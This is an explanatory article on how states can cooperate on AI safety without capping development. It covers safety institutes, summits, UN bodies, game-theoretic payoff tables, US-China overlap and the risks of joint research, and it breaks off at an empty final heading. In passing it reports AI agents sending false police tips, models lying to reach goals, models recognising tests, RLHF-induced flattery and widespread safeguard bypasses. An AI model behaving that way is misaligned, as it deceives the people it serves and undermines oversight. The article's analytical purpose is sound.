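# International cooperation on AI safety without limits on development: joint research, misuse prevention, alignment standards and societal adaptation

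## What states can agree on without capping AI development

International cooperation on AI safety is joint work by governments to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence may cause. Some proposals include a development cap, an agreed limit on how fast developers may build AI systems or on how large or capable those systems may become. One form is a pause, in which every party would stop training new models above a certain level for a set time. Another is a compute ceiling, which would allow training to continue but limit the amount of computation used in any single training run. A country can also set a cap in its own law. US Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, has co-sponsored a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties similar to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*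 (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Much cooperation on AI safety requires no limit on development. In joint safety research, scientists from several countries agree on the open problems, as in the Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Research Priorities, or work on them together. In joint testing, state institutes run the same tests on the same model or system. In July 2025, a group of these institutes jointly tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, focusing mainly on leaks of sensitive information and on cybersecurity. Misuse prevention aims to stop people from deliberately using AI to do harm. For example, states might all require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous pathogens, so that someone who got instructions from a chatbot could not simply buy the material abroad.

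Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Alignment standards are shared written requirements for how developers build, test, document or audit alignment. A network of state institutes took an early step towards such standards in 2026, when it completed guidance for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the guidance, which ranges from choosing benchmarks to keeping logs.

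Incident warning means that a government tells others about an incident, such as an AI system breaking into a company's network, quickly enough for them to look for the same intrusion. Societal adaptation means changing institutions, defences, work and incomes to reduce the harm from a given level of AI capability, for example by retraining workers. Delegates from over 100 countries and international organisations called for both early-warning systems and retraining at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to KBC's *Global leaders back new framework for AI governance at Shanghai Summit* (2026).

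The line between these forms of cooperation and a cap is not entirely clear. A standard that requires a developer to finish certain tests before release will take time to meet, and a developer that fails the tests may have to hold a model back. But the standard governs only safety practices, so a developer that meets it can still build models of any capability as fast as it likes.

### Why the risks cross borders

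Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities sit mainly in the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes how this leaves other countries dependent on technologies that they neither develop nor fully control, and choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can later withdraw access to it. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in this form in June 2026. The US government's testing centre assessed the model, according to the standards agency NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but an assessment cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A country's exposure therefore depends heavily on which safeguards foreign companies chose and foreign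 governments required.

Three kinds of harm cross borders this way, and they have different causes. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person or group, who may be in one country, use a model from another and attack a third. Misalignment occurs when the system itself does something that its developers and users did not intend, and every country that runs the same model is exposed to the same defect. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, referred to both when he said, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users".

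AI can disrupt society even when every system works as intended and every user obeys the law, for example if firms automate jobs faster than people can retrain. The cause of such disruption often comes from abroad, but most of the remedies (schools, labour law, public budgets) are domestic.

The distinction matters because a measure against one of these harms may do nothing about another. Screening customers, for example, will stop some criminals but won't fix a misaligned system. Some cases are also hard to classify. An AI agent recently sent a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Whether that was misuse or misalignment depends on what its user had told it to do.

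### Coordination and collaboration

Governments that coordinate pursue agreed goals in parallel. Governments that collaborate do the work together. Cooperation covers both.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 is an example of coordination. Ministers agreed on common aims for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. One aim was to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without mitigation. Each government then decided for itself whether and how to act. The joint test of July 2025 was an example of collaboration. Institutes running a joint test have to agree on what to test, which tasks to use and how to score them before they can compare results, and each institute sees something of how the others work.

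Coordination is easy to enter but hard to check, since a government can sign a statement and do nothing for a long time before its partners notice. Collaboration is easier to check, because partners can see when an institute hasn't run its share of a joint test. But partners who collaborate also learn about one another's methods, and perhaps about one another's weaknesses.

### Institutes, summits and UN bodies

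An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. Several institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The American institute was renamed again in October 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

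An institute's powers depend on its national law. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. According to NIST, its remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which makes it an awkward partner for anyone who wants legally binding common standards. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over providers of general-purpose models on the European market. It can request documents from them, evaluate their models and ask for corrective measures, and a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

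Most of these bodies are small. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported. Canada has set aside C$50 million over five years and Singapore S$10 million a year, so the British budget is the exception. CAISSI's independence is also in doubt because the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited the news website The Information. Foreign governments that rely on American test results may not get to see them.

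Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the network began that November. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, a change members confirmed in San Diego. Its ten members are the European Union and nine states: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member, although it is one of the two countries where AI capability is concentrated. India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, is not a member either.

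The network can compare methods, test systems jointly and publish guidance, but no company or member has to follow that guidance. Members also have their own aims. NIST stated in February 2026 that the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

The institutes and their network grew out of a series of summits of political leaders that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to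 host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

This series of summits has a fair record of starting initiatives, but a summit cannot oblige anyone to continue them. A government that dislikes the final text can also refuse to sign it, as the American and British governments did in Paris. The emphasis changes with the host as well. Bletchley was a "Safety" summit, Paris an "Action" summit and New Delhi an "Impact" summit.

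The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, the harm it may cause and what might reduce that harm. Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the first edition, published in January 2025, and the second came out in February 2026. The experts sort the risks into malicious use, technical failures and systemic risks, which is close to the division above. They assess evidence and leave policy choices to governments, but the United States still withheld its support from the second edition.

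The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote that August, created two more bodies with a far wider membership: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military matters, so neither can take up autonomous weapons or the use of AI by armed forces.

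The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The members must synthesise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may tell governments that safeguards are falling behind but may not prescribe a remedy. In their preliminary report of 1 July 2026, they noted that policymakers need evidence in order to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. This difficulty affects every form of cooperation described here.

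The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Every government has an equal seat, including the many that no institute network or leaders' club has invited. The Dialogue may meet for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs then issue a non-binding summary. In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and access to AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A state that brings a safety proposal to this forum should therefore expect others to ask what it offers in return.

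The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea. They have a harder assignment than their predecessors. They must consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a UN review in September 2027, as the Center on International Cooperation explains in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms. Expectations should be modest, since Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible", as quoted in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

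### What each form asks of a state

A government that wants to join in has to give something up, and what it gives up differs from form to form.

| Form | Chief demand | What the state provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint safety research | Money | Grants, researchers, computing time |
| Joint testing | Information, some money | Test methods, skilled staff, access to models |
| Misuse prevention | Law and restraint | Duties on companies; secrecy about dangerous material |
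| Alignment standards | Law, if they are to bind | National rules that refer to the shared text |
| Incident warning | Information | Prompt disclosure of events it might prefer to hide |
| Societal adaptation | Money and law | Retraining, income support, stronger defences |

Money is the easiest of these to promise, because a government can decide alone how much to spend and when to stop. Legal commitments take longer to make and are harder to reverse, so partners value them and governments hesitate to make them. Sharing information costs little, but it can embarrass a ministry or help a competitor or a criminal. Canada's institute, in guidance that AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards and data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

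States that cooperate without capping AI development still have to refrain from certain acts, such as publishing a dangerous dataset or letting a company sell to customers it has not checked. But they and their rivals remain free to train more capable models.

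## Choosing the problem and the partners

A government that wants to cooperate on AI safety has to work out which agreements its partners would have reason to keep. Some agreements hold without enforcement, because each state does best by following them as long as the others do. Others give every state an incentive to cheat, and they collapse unless the partners can detect and punish cheating.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts international problems by what it takes to solve them. He focuses on global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit every country and which one country can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Because nobody can shut a country out of the benefit, each country is tempted to free-ride, leaving others to provide the good.

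### Barrett's five types

A single-best-effort good is something that one country, or a few, can supply for everyone, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. A weakest-link good depends on the state that contributes least. Polio, for example, can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. An aggregate-effort good depends on the combined efforts of all states, so the absence of a small one hardly matters. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much.

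Mutual restraint means agreeing on what states should not do. Barrett's last type, coordination, means agreeing on a common rule. The Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) lists international time as an example. "Common standard" is a clearer name for this type, since "coordination" also has a broader meaning.

Free-riding is easiest to see in aggregate efforts. Suppose ten countries can each spend $1 million on safety research, and every million spent is worth $300,000 to each of the ten. The group gains $3 million for each million spent, but the country that pays gets back only $300,000, so each country would rather let the others pay.

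The forms of AI cooperation fit these types unevenly:

| Form | Closest type | Where the fit is poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint safety research | Single best effort for a breakthrough, aggregate effort for routine evidence | A discovery protects nobody until developers use it |
| Joint testing | Aggregate effort | Testers can keep their results to themselves |
| Misuse prevention | Weakest link, or mutual restraint where companies profit from careless sales | Partial coverage still stops some attackers |
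| Alignment standards | Common standard | A costly requirement gives states a reason to cheat |
| Incident warning | Aggregate effort | A government can warn its allies and nobody else |
| Societal adaptation | Mostly none | Most of the benefit stays in the country that pays |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies three of the types to AI. Its 16 authors come from institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua University. The paper treats advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as single best efforts, and basic safety monitoring in every country as a weakest-link good. It classes the joint writing of assessment standards as an aggregate effort. If too few countries take part, developers may move to those with looser rules, so a government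 shouldn't assume that a standard will be followed without enforcement.

Blomquist and colleagues also find that AI safety is only partly a public good. Knowledge of how to make a system safe spreads easily, but the computing power and specialists needed to produce it are scarce. States may also hold back a safety method because it makes systems more capable, an effect known as capability spillover. Blomquist and colleagues think that incident protocols, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capability work, but that alignment research is much harder.

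The label also creates political problems. Calling safety everybody's responsibility can take pressure off the few states and companies that build frontier models. Developing countries may also suspect that safety rules will hold back their growth, as they suspected of emissions limits in the climate negotiations. But a powerful state may gain so much from safety that it pays for some of it whatever the others do. Research funding is therefore a better place to start voluntary cooperation than one would expect from the free-rider argument alone.

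### Three payoff tables

The numbers in the next three tables are illustrative, and higher numbers are better. In the first two, country A's payoff comes first in each cell and country B's second.

The first case is mutual restraint. Companies in countries A and B can sell access to a powerful model without checking who their customers are. The revenue goes to the seller's country, but misuse harms both countries.

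| | B checks customers | B does not check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A checks customers** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not check** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B checks, A gets 4 by not checking and 3 by checking. If B does not check, A gets 2 by not checking and 1 by checking. A does better by not checking in either case, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) describes the lack of any authority above the players as fatal to the collective good when they meet only once.

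The partners can avoid this outcome by attaching a penalty to not checking. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 point makes checking the better choice whatever the other side does. They can also rely on repetition. Suppose both countries stop checking for good once either one cheats. The cheater gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so cheating isn't worthwhile if each round matters more than half as much as the one before it. But both remedies need verification, which means confirming compliance in ways the other side accepts. If A can't find out what B's companies are doing, neither the penalty nor the threat of ending cooperation will deter B from cheating.

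A common standard gives the two countries different incentives. Suppose A and B each have their own format for reporting safety test results, and each wants to be able to read the other's reports.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A uses A's format** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's format** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once both countries use A's format, B gets 3 points and would get only 1 if it left, so the agreement needs no inspectors. The difficulty is in choosing the format, because each country would prefer its own and may hold out for it. But the choice is worth only one point to each country, while each loses at least two if they fail to agree.

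Not every standard works like this. If a standard requires months of testing before release, a country could announce that it has adopted the standard and quietly let its companies skip the tests. The payoffs are then similar to those for checking customers. Negotiators can ask whether a partner would gain by secretly ignoring the rule while everyone else followed it. If so, they need a way to verify compliance as well as a written agreement.

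For the weakest-link case, suppose ten countries can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Each country loses 1 point by screening and gains 5 points if an attack is prevented, but the attacker orders from any country that does not screen.

| | Each of the nine | The tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **All ten screen** | 4 | 4 |
| **Nine screen, the tenth does not** | −1 | 0 |
| **Nobody screens** | 0 | 0 |

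The tenth country has no reason to cheat here, since it gains 4 points by joining, but it needs confidence in the other nine. Screening is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others screen is above one in five. If their decisions are independent, the tenth country has to be about 84% confident that each one will screen. A government that put each chance at 80% would sensibly stay out.

The tenth country may also be too poor to screen. If screening uses up 6 of its points, joining leaves it 1 point worse off even when everyone else screens. The other nine could give it 0.2 points each, which would leave it 0.8 points ahead and each of them with 3.8. A penalty would work poorly against a country that lacks the means to comply. Anomaly argues more generally that weakest-link goods give each nation a reason to support the development and stability of all the others.

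The table also exaggerates, because some attackers won't find the tenth country or won't manage to import what they ordered there. If screening by nine countries stopped 40% of attacks, each of the nine would be 1 point better off, so they could start without waiting for the tenth.

### Where American and Chinese interests overlap

The actual benefits of cooperation depend on what each government regards as harm. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison of the two leading AI powers on this question in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and sorted 430 quotations by the risk or governance method each discussed.

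They then rated how much the two countries agreed on each topic. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. Two authors rated each topic independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how consistently the researchers had sorted the quotations, so the ratings are informed judgments.

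Overlap was strong on two risks: systems that give users too little information, and systems that work unreliably. It was also strong on two approaches to governance: using AI to improve safety, and bringing different stakeholders together. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and on model evaluations, adversarial testing and external audits. It was weak on privacy, liability, information disclosure and controls on data or computing power.

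The moderate ratings leave out some important differences. Both sides worried about chemical and biological weapons, for instance, but they framed the danger differently. The American documents focused on how much AI would help someone build a weapon, beyond what that person could already find on the internet. One Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. The American documents also focused far more on AI systems that persuade people, copy themselves or escape human control.

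Chinese testing also concentrated more on politically sensitive speech. Chinese experts have warned that AI might help users produce content that violates "Socialist values", according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Anomaly argues that a public good has to be something everyone recognises as a benefit, and objects that Barrett stretches the idea to matters such as cloning, on which people disagree. The objection also applies to AI, because an American negotiator who offers to cooperate on "safe" AI may be offering something the Chinese side understands quite differently. It is better to name a harm that documents from both countries treat as a danger, such as the theft of a model's parameters by criminals.

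Siddiqui and colleagues recommend government talks on testing for capabilities that matter to national security and on keeping advanced AI from non-state groups. They would leave reliability and robustness to standards bodies, which could treat them as ordinary product safety. They also warn that dialogue isn't necessarily most valuable where there is common ground. Reliability may be easy to discuss because little is at stake.

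Their evidence is also dated. The American evidence relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. Chinese practice has changed too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier risks have become more like American and British ones and use some of the same methods. Negotiators should treat the 2024 ratings as a list of possible topics and check each one against current documents.

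### What a partner can deliver

A government may share an interest and still lack the staff, laws or channels to act on it. One way to check is to use the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, which assesses how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks on six dimensions: institutions, technical evaluation, compliance, emergency response, accountability and international cooperation.

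The dimensions contain 22 indicators, which the assessors split into 130 yes-or-no questions. One question is whether incident reporting covers near misses, events that almost caused harm. Each "yes" required a public document as evidence. For each indicator, the assessors then placed each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D at the bottom. They regard the top two, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not combine the tiers into a national score or ranking.

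| What a partner might have to do | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Write and update standards | 16 |
| Join international bodies and share test methods | 14 |
| Research safety and model risks | 11 |
| Test systems adversarially and audit their safety | 9 or fewer |
| Notify other countries of risks and hold joint exercises | 7 |
| Report incidents and share near misses | 6 |
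| Restrict how developers deploy AI | 5 |

Twice as many countries have stable arrangements for joining international bodies as for notifying other countries of risks. Membership of a network is therefore weak evidence that a partner will pass on a warning. High-income countries did better overall, but the sample includes only three lower-middle- or low-income countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), too few to say much about poorer states in general. The indicators do not cover retraining or income support, so they are little help in choosing partners for societal adaptation.

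The table's rows are not strictly comparable because their tier rules differ. A country can reach tier A on standards by publishing some, joining the relevant international committee and having a plan for more. To reach tier A on deployment, its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with good rules but no occasion to use them would miss that tier. Part of the gap between 16 and 5 may therefore come from the scoring.

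The assessors recorded "no" whenever they found no evidence in the public documents they searched, up to 31 August 2026. This favours governments that publish a lot over those that keep their exercises or contacts confidential. A "yes" does not show quality. For example, dedicated public funding of any size counts, so the funding question would not distinguish the American testing institute from its much better-funded British counterpart.

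Who produced the assessment also matters. The writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself. Zeng Yi, who is at both Renmin and the Beijing institute, led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a co-author of the public-good paper. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. China is one of the 24 countries, and some of the evidence is companies' own disclosures. A government that relies on the results should check a few answers for itself, although none of this shows that the results are wrong.

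The assessors' questions may be more useful than their results, because an official can put the relevant ones to a prospective partner and ask for confidential evidence that the assessors couldn't see. For an agreement on incident warning, the official might ask who receives reports at night, whether that person may contact a foreign government, and when the two sides last tested the process.

### Small groups, pairs of rivals and universal forums

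A small group of like-minded states can move quickly and share material they would never publish, which suits joint testing and research that a few rich countries can fund themselves. The group can also agree on a common standard, which outsiders may adopt if the members' markets are large enough. But it can't close a gap in a country outside it or restrain a rival, and it may provoke a competing group. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. If that body and the existing network of institutes adopted incompatible test methods, both would be worse off.

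An agreement on mutual restraint has to include the states that could do the most harm, and these are often rivals. Such an agreement is easier to enforce between two states, because each can answer a breach by withholding something from the other. In a large group, a state that stops cooperating to punish one cheat also hurts all the other members.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives several examples of rivals who found cooperation on safety worthwhile. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. America benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons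 under human control.

Partnerships between two countries also have drawbacks. A dispute over trade or territory can stop the talks, sensitive information can leak through joint work, and other countries have no say in risks they share. The two governments may also cooperate much less than their scientists do. China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, but AI was not on the agenda of a Biden–Xi summit until 2023.

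The AI summits include more countries than a small club but fewer than a universal forum. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy credits them with securing concrete commitments from both governments and companies. Including both can keep a country's developers involved when its government doesn't sign. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but not the governments' statement at Seoul the next year, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI did join the companies' pledges there.

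When safety depends on the least protected country, a universal forum such as the UN's Global Dialogue can reach that country and find out what help it needs. It also gives rules a legitimacy that smaller groups can't. But its members agree slowly and only on modest texts, and nobody will discuss a dangerous vulnerability in front of nearly 200 governments.

Partners can also start with a small group and add other countries later, if staying out is worse for them than joining. Anomaly describes Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could free-ride. Anomaly thinks this only partly explains the treaties' different results, because ozone-depleting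 chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. The Montreal approach is therefore most promising for cheap measures. Screening DNA orders may well be one, but countries would be much less willing to accept months of extra testing for every frontier model.

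## Setting up joint safety research

Cooperation often starts with joint research, because each partner can fund its share without passing a law. The partners have to choose a topic, decide what each will keep secret, and organise the work. These decisions depend on one another. For example, two rivals might be able to study a sensitive topic if each works in its own laboratory and they compare only results, but not if their staff share a building and a computer.

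### Choosing a topic

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists many candidates for joint research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, and it came out in July, two months after they met in Singapore. The steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office are also listed as contributors, but the American institute is not. The document does not commit any government to fund the research.

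It groups the research into four areas:

| Area | Purpose | Example of an open problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Estimate how likely and how severe a harm is | Tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested |
| Development | Build systems that behave as intended | Open-weight models that users cannot easily retrain for harmful purposes |
| Control | Monitor running systems and intervene | Checking whether an AI system that supervises other systems is itself trustworthy |
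| Societal resilience | Prepare society for failures and misuse | Tracing harmful models and AI agents as they spread |

Societal resilience became a separate area in 2026, after a year in which growing misuse and malfunctions had exposed the limits of prevention.

The contributors call some topics "areas of mutual interest", on which competitors can work together without giving up much. They compare these to aviation safety, on which the rivals Boeing and Airbus cooperate. One such topic is filters that remove bioweapon protocols and child sexual abuse material from training data. Filters are easy to share, and no developer benefits from having such content. Another is hardware that can prove who is running which computation, where and on what scale, without revealing commercial secrets. The contributors also list thresholds for unacceptable risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, the management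 of open-weight models, incident reporting and common protocols for AI agents. They did not all agree on which topics should come first, so a government can't treat the list as a ranking.

A joint research programme should check whether a lack of knowledge is the obstacle. The contributors consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature and blame the remaining problems on poor standardisation and adoption, so another research grant would add little.

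Much of the science of safeguarding open-weight models is still missing. Machine unlearning is meant to remove a dangerous capability from a finished model, but the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, so a determined user can restore the capability. Filtering the training data looks more promising. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological hazards before training a model, which made it over ten times as resistant to relearning that material as models safeguarded after training. Researchers don't yet know which other capabilities filtering works for, and experiments are slow and expensive because each one requires training a model from scratch. Two governments could reasonably share that cost.

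### What a rival could gain

A topic may be worth studying and still be too dangerous to study with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of such cooperation:

- It may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It may advance the rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
- It may expose sensitive information. A study of AI-enabled cyberattacks, for instance, might require details of a country's digital infrastructure.
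- It may give the rival an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

Under ordinary research-security rules, academics typically have to check whether a foreign partner has military links or is on a sanctions list, and whether the work involves export-controlled items. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these rules take account of the specific technology. A researcher could follow all of them and still share a safety method that makes a rival's models much more capable.

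Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how such capability spillover happens. A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't make it good at following instructions. Developers then show people pairs of the model's answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as a score, then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores. If people prefer answers that refuse to help with crimes, the model learns to refuse. But people also prefer answers that are clear and do what the user asked, so the same training makes the model more useful. A state that shared RLHF purely for safety reasons would also help its rival build better products.

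The safety gain can also be incomplete. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval may learn to flatter them.

Testing methods can also help developers make models more capable. Researchers discovered that asking a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Evaluators use this instruction to find out the most a model can do, and developers have built it into some of their models' standing prompts.

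*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores rose as models became more capable. According to more recent findings in the Singapore Consensus, frontier models now make up facts less often, but researchers have caught some of them making false statements to achieve a goal. Safeguards also remain weak. Participants in one large competition found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

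Developers have commercial reasons to improve any safety score that rises with capability, so public money probably adds less there. Research on resistance to attack and honesty under pressure looks like a better use of it. But a correlation between safety scores and capability across models doesn't show that a particular safety project would make models more capable, so the partners have to examine the project itself.

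### Which research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues assess their four risks in four areas of research where rivals already cooperate or experts have proposed that they do so. Verification methods confirm claims about an AI system or related resources, such as how much computing power a data centre contains. Protocols are written procedures, for example for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations measure what a system can do and how safely it behaves.

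Verification means checking a developer's claim, such as a statement that it trained a model on a certain dataset. Evaluation, such as finding out what data an unfamiliar model was trained on, produces new knowledge that a rival might use.

| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
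| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols have the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all the partners already know, and partners can write them without access to each other's systems. The danger is political, because states and companies have used international standard-setting to favour their own industries, and the same pressure could make a protocol less scientifically sound.

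Verification suits joint research because the partners can decide in advance what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let other countries photograph their territory from aircraft, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. AI verification could have similar limits. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may still see how its owner protects it. A partner could also build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults in it.

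Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety research can also train other models, although the partners may notice such use on a machine they share. Evaluations are risky when they cover weapons or cyberattacks, because the testers need specialist knowledge that governments guard. A reliable test of a dangerous capability also lets anyone trying to build that capability measure their progress. The Singapore Consensus nevertheless counts such tests as a mutual interest, since every country can benefit from good tests even if none wants to share them in full with a rival.

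The United States and the Soviet Union developed verification methods together during the Cold War. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the two governments agreed on stricter verification.

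The experiment shows that rivals will admit each other's experts to make a narrow measurement if both want the result. But the scientists knew exactly what to measure, and instruments can detect the shock waves from a nuclear explosion far away. No one has an equivalent measure of how well a model is aligned, and most of the evidence is on private companies' computers. A joint AI project should therefore start by checking a narrower claim, such as that a company ran a particular test on a particular model.

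A leading state can also give a finished safety device to its rival, as the United States did when it shared with the Soviet Union its designs for nuclear locks, known as permissive action links. The locks were easy to explain and did not make Soviet weapons more powerful. Many AI safety methods lack one or both of these advantages. RLHF makes a model more useful, and some other methods may be hard to apply well without detailed knowledge of how developers trained the model. AI developers also have to repeat much of their safety work for each new model, so a method shared once would soon be out of date. The nuclear example applies best to simple tools with no purpose other than safety.

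Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits for later research, so they don't claim to have found the best areas for it. A protocol could be safe to share and still achieve nothing. They don't advise states to avoid infrastructure or evaluations, and they accept that their list of risks may be incomplete. Their ratings are based on judgment, not measurement. The biggest gap is that none of the four areas covers the training methods central to alignment research, where spillover is hardest to prevent. A government that wants to share those methods has to assess them case by case.

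### Checking a proposed project

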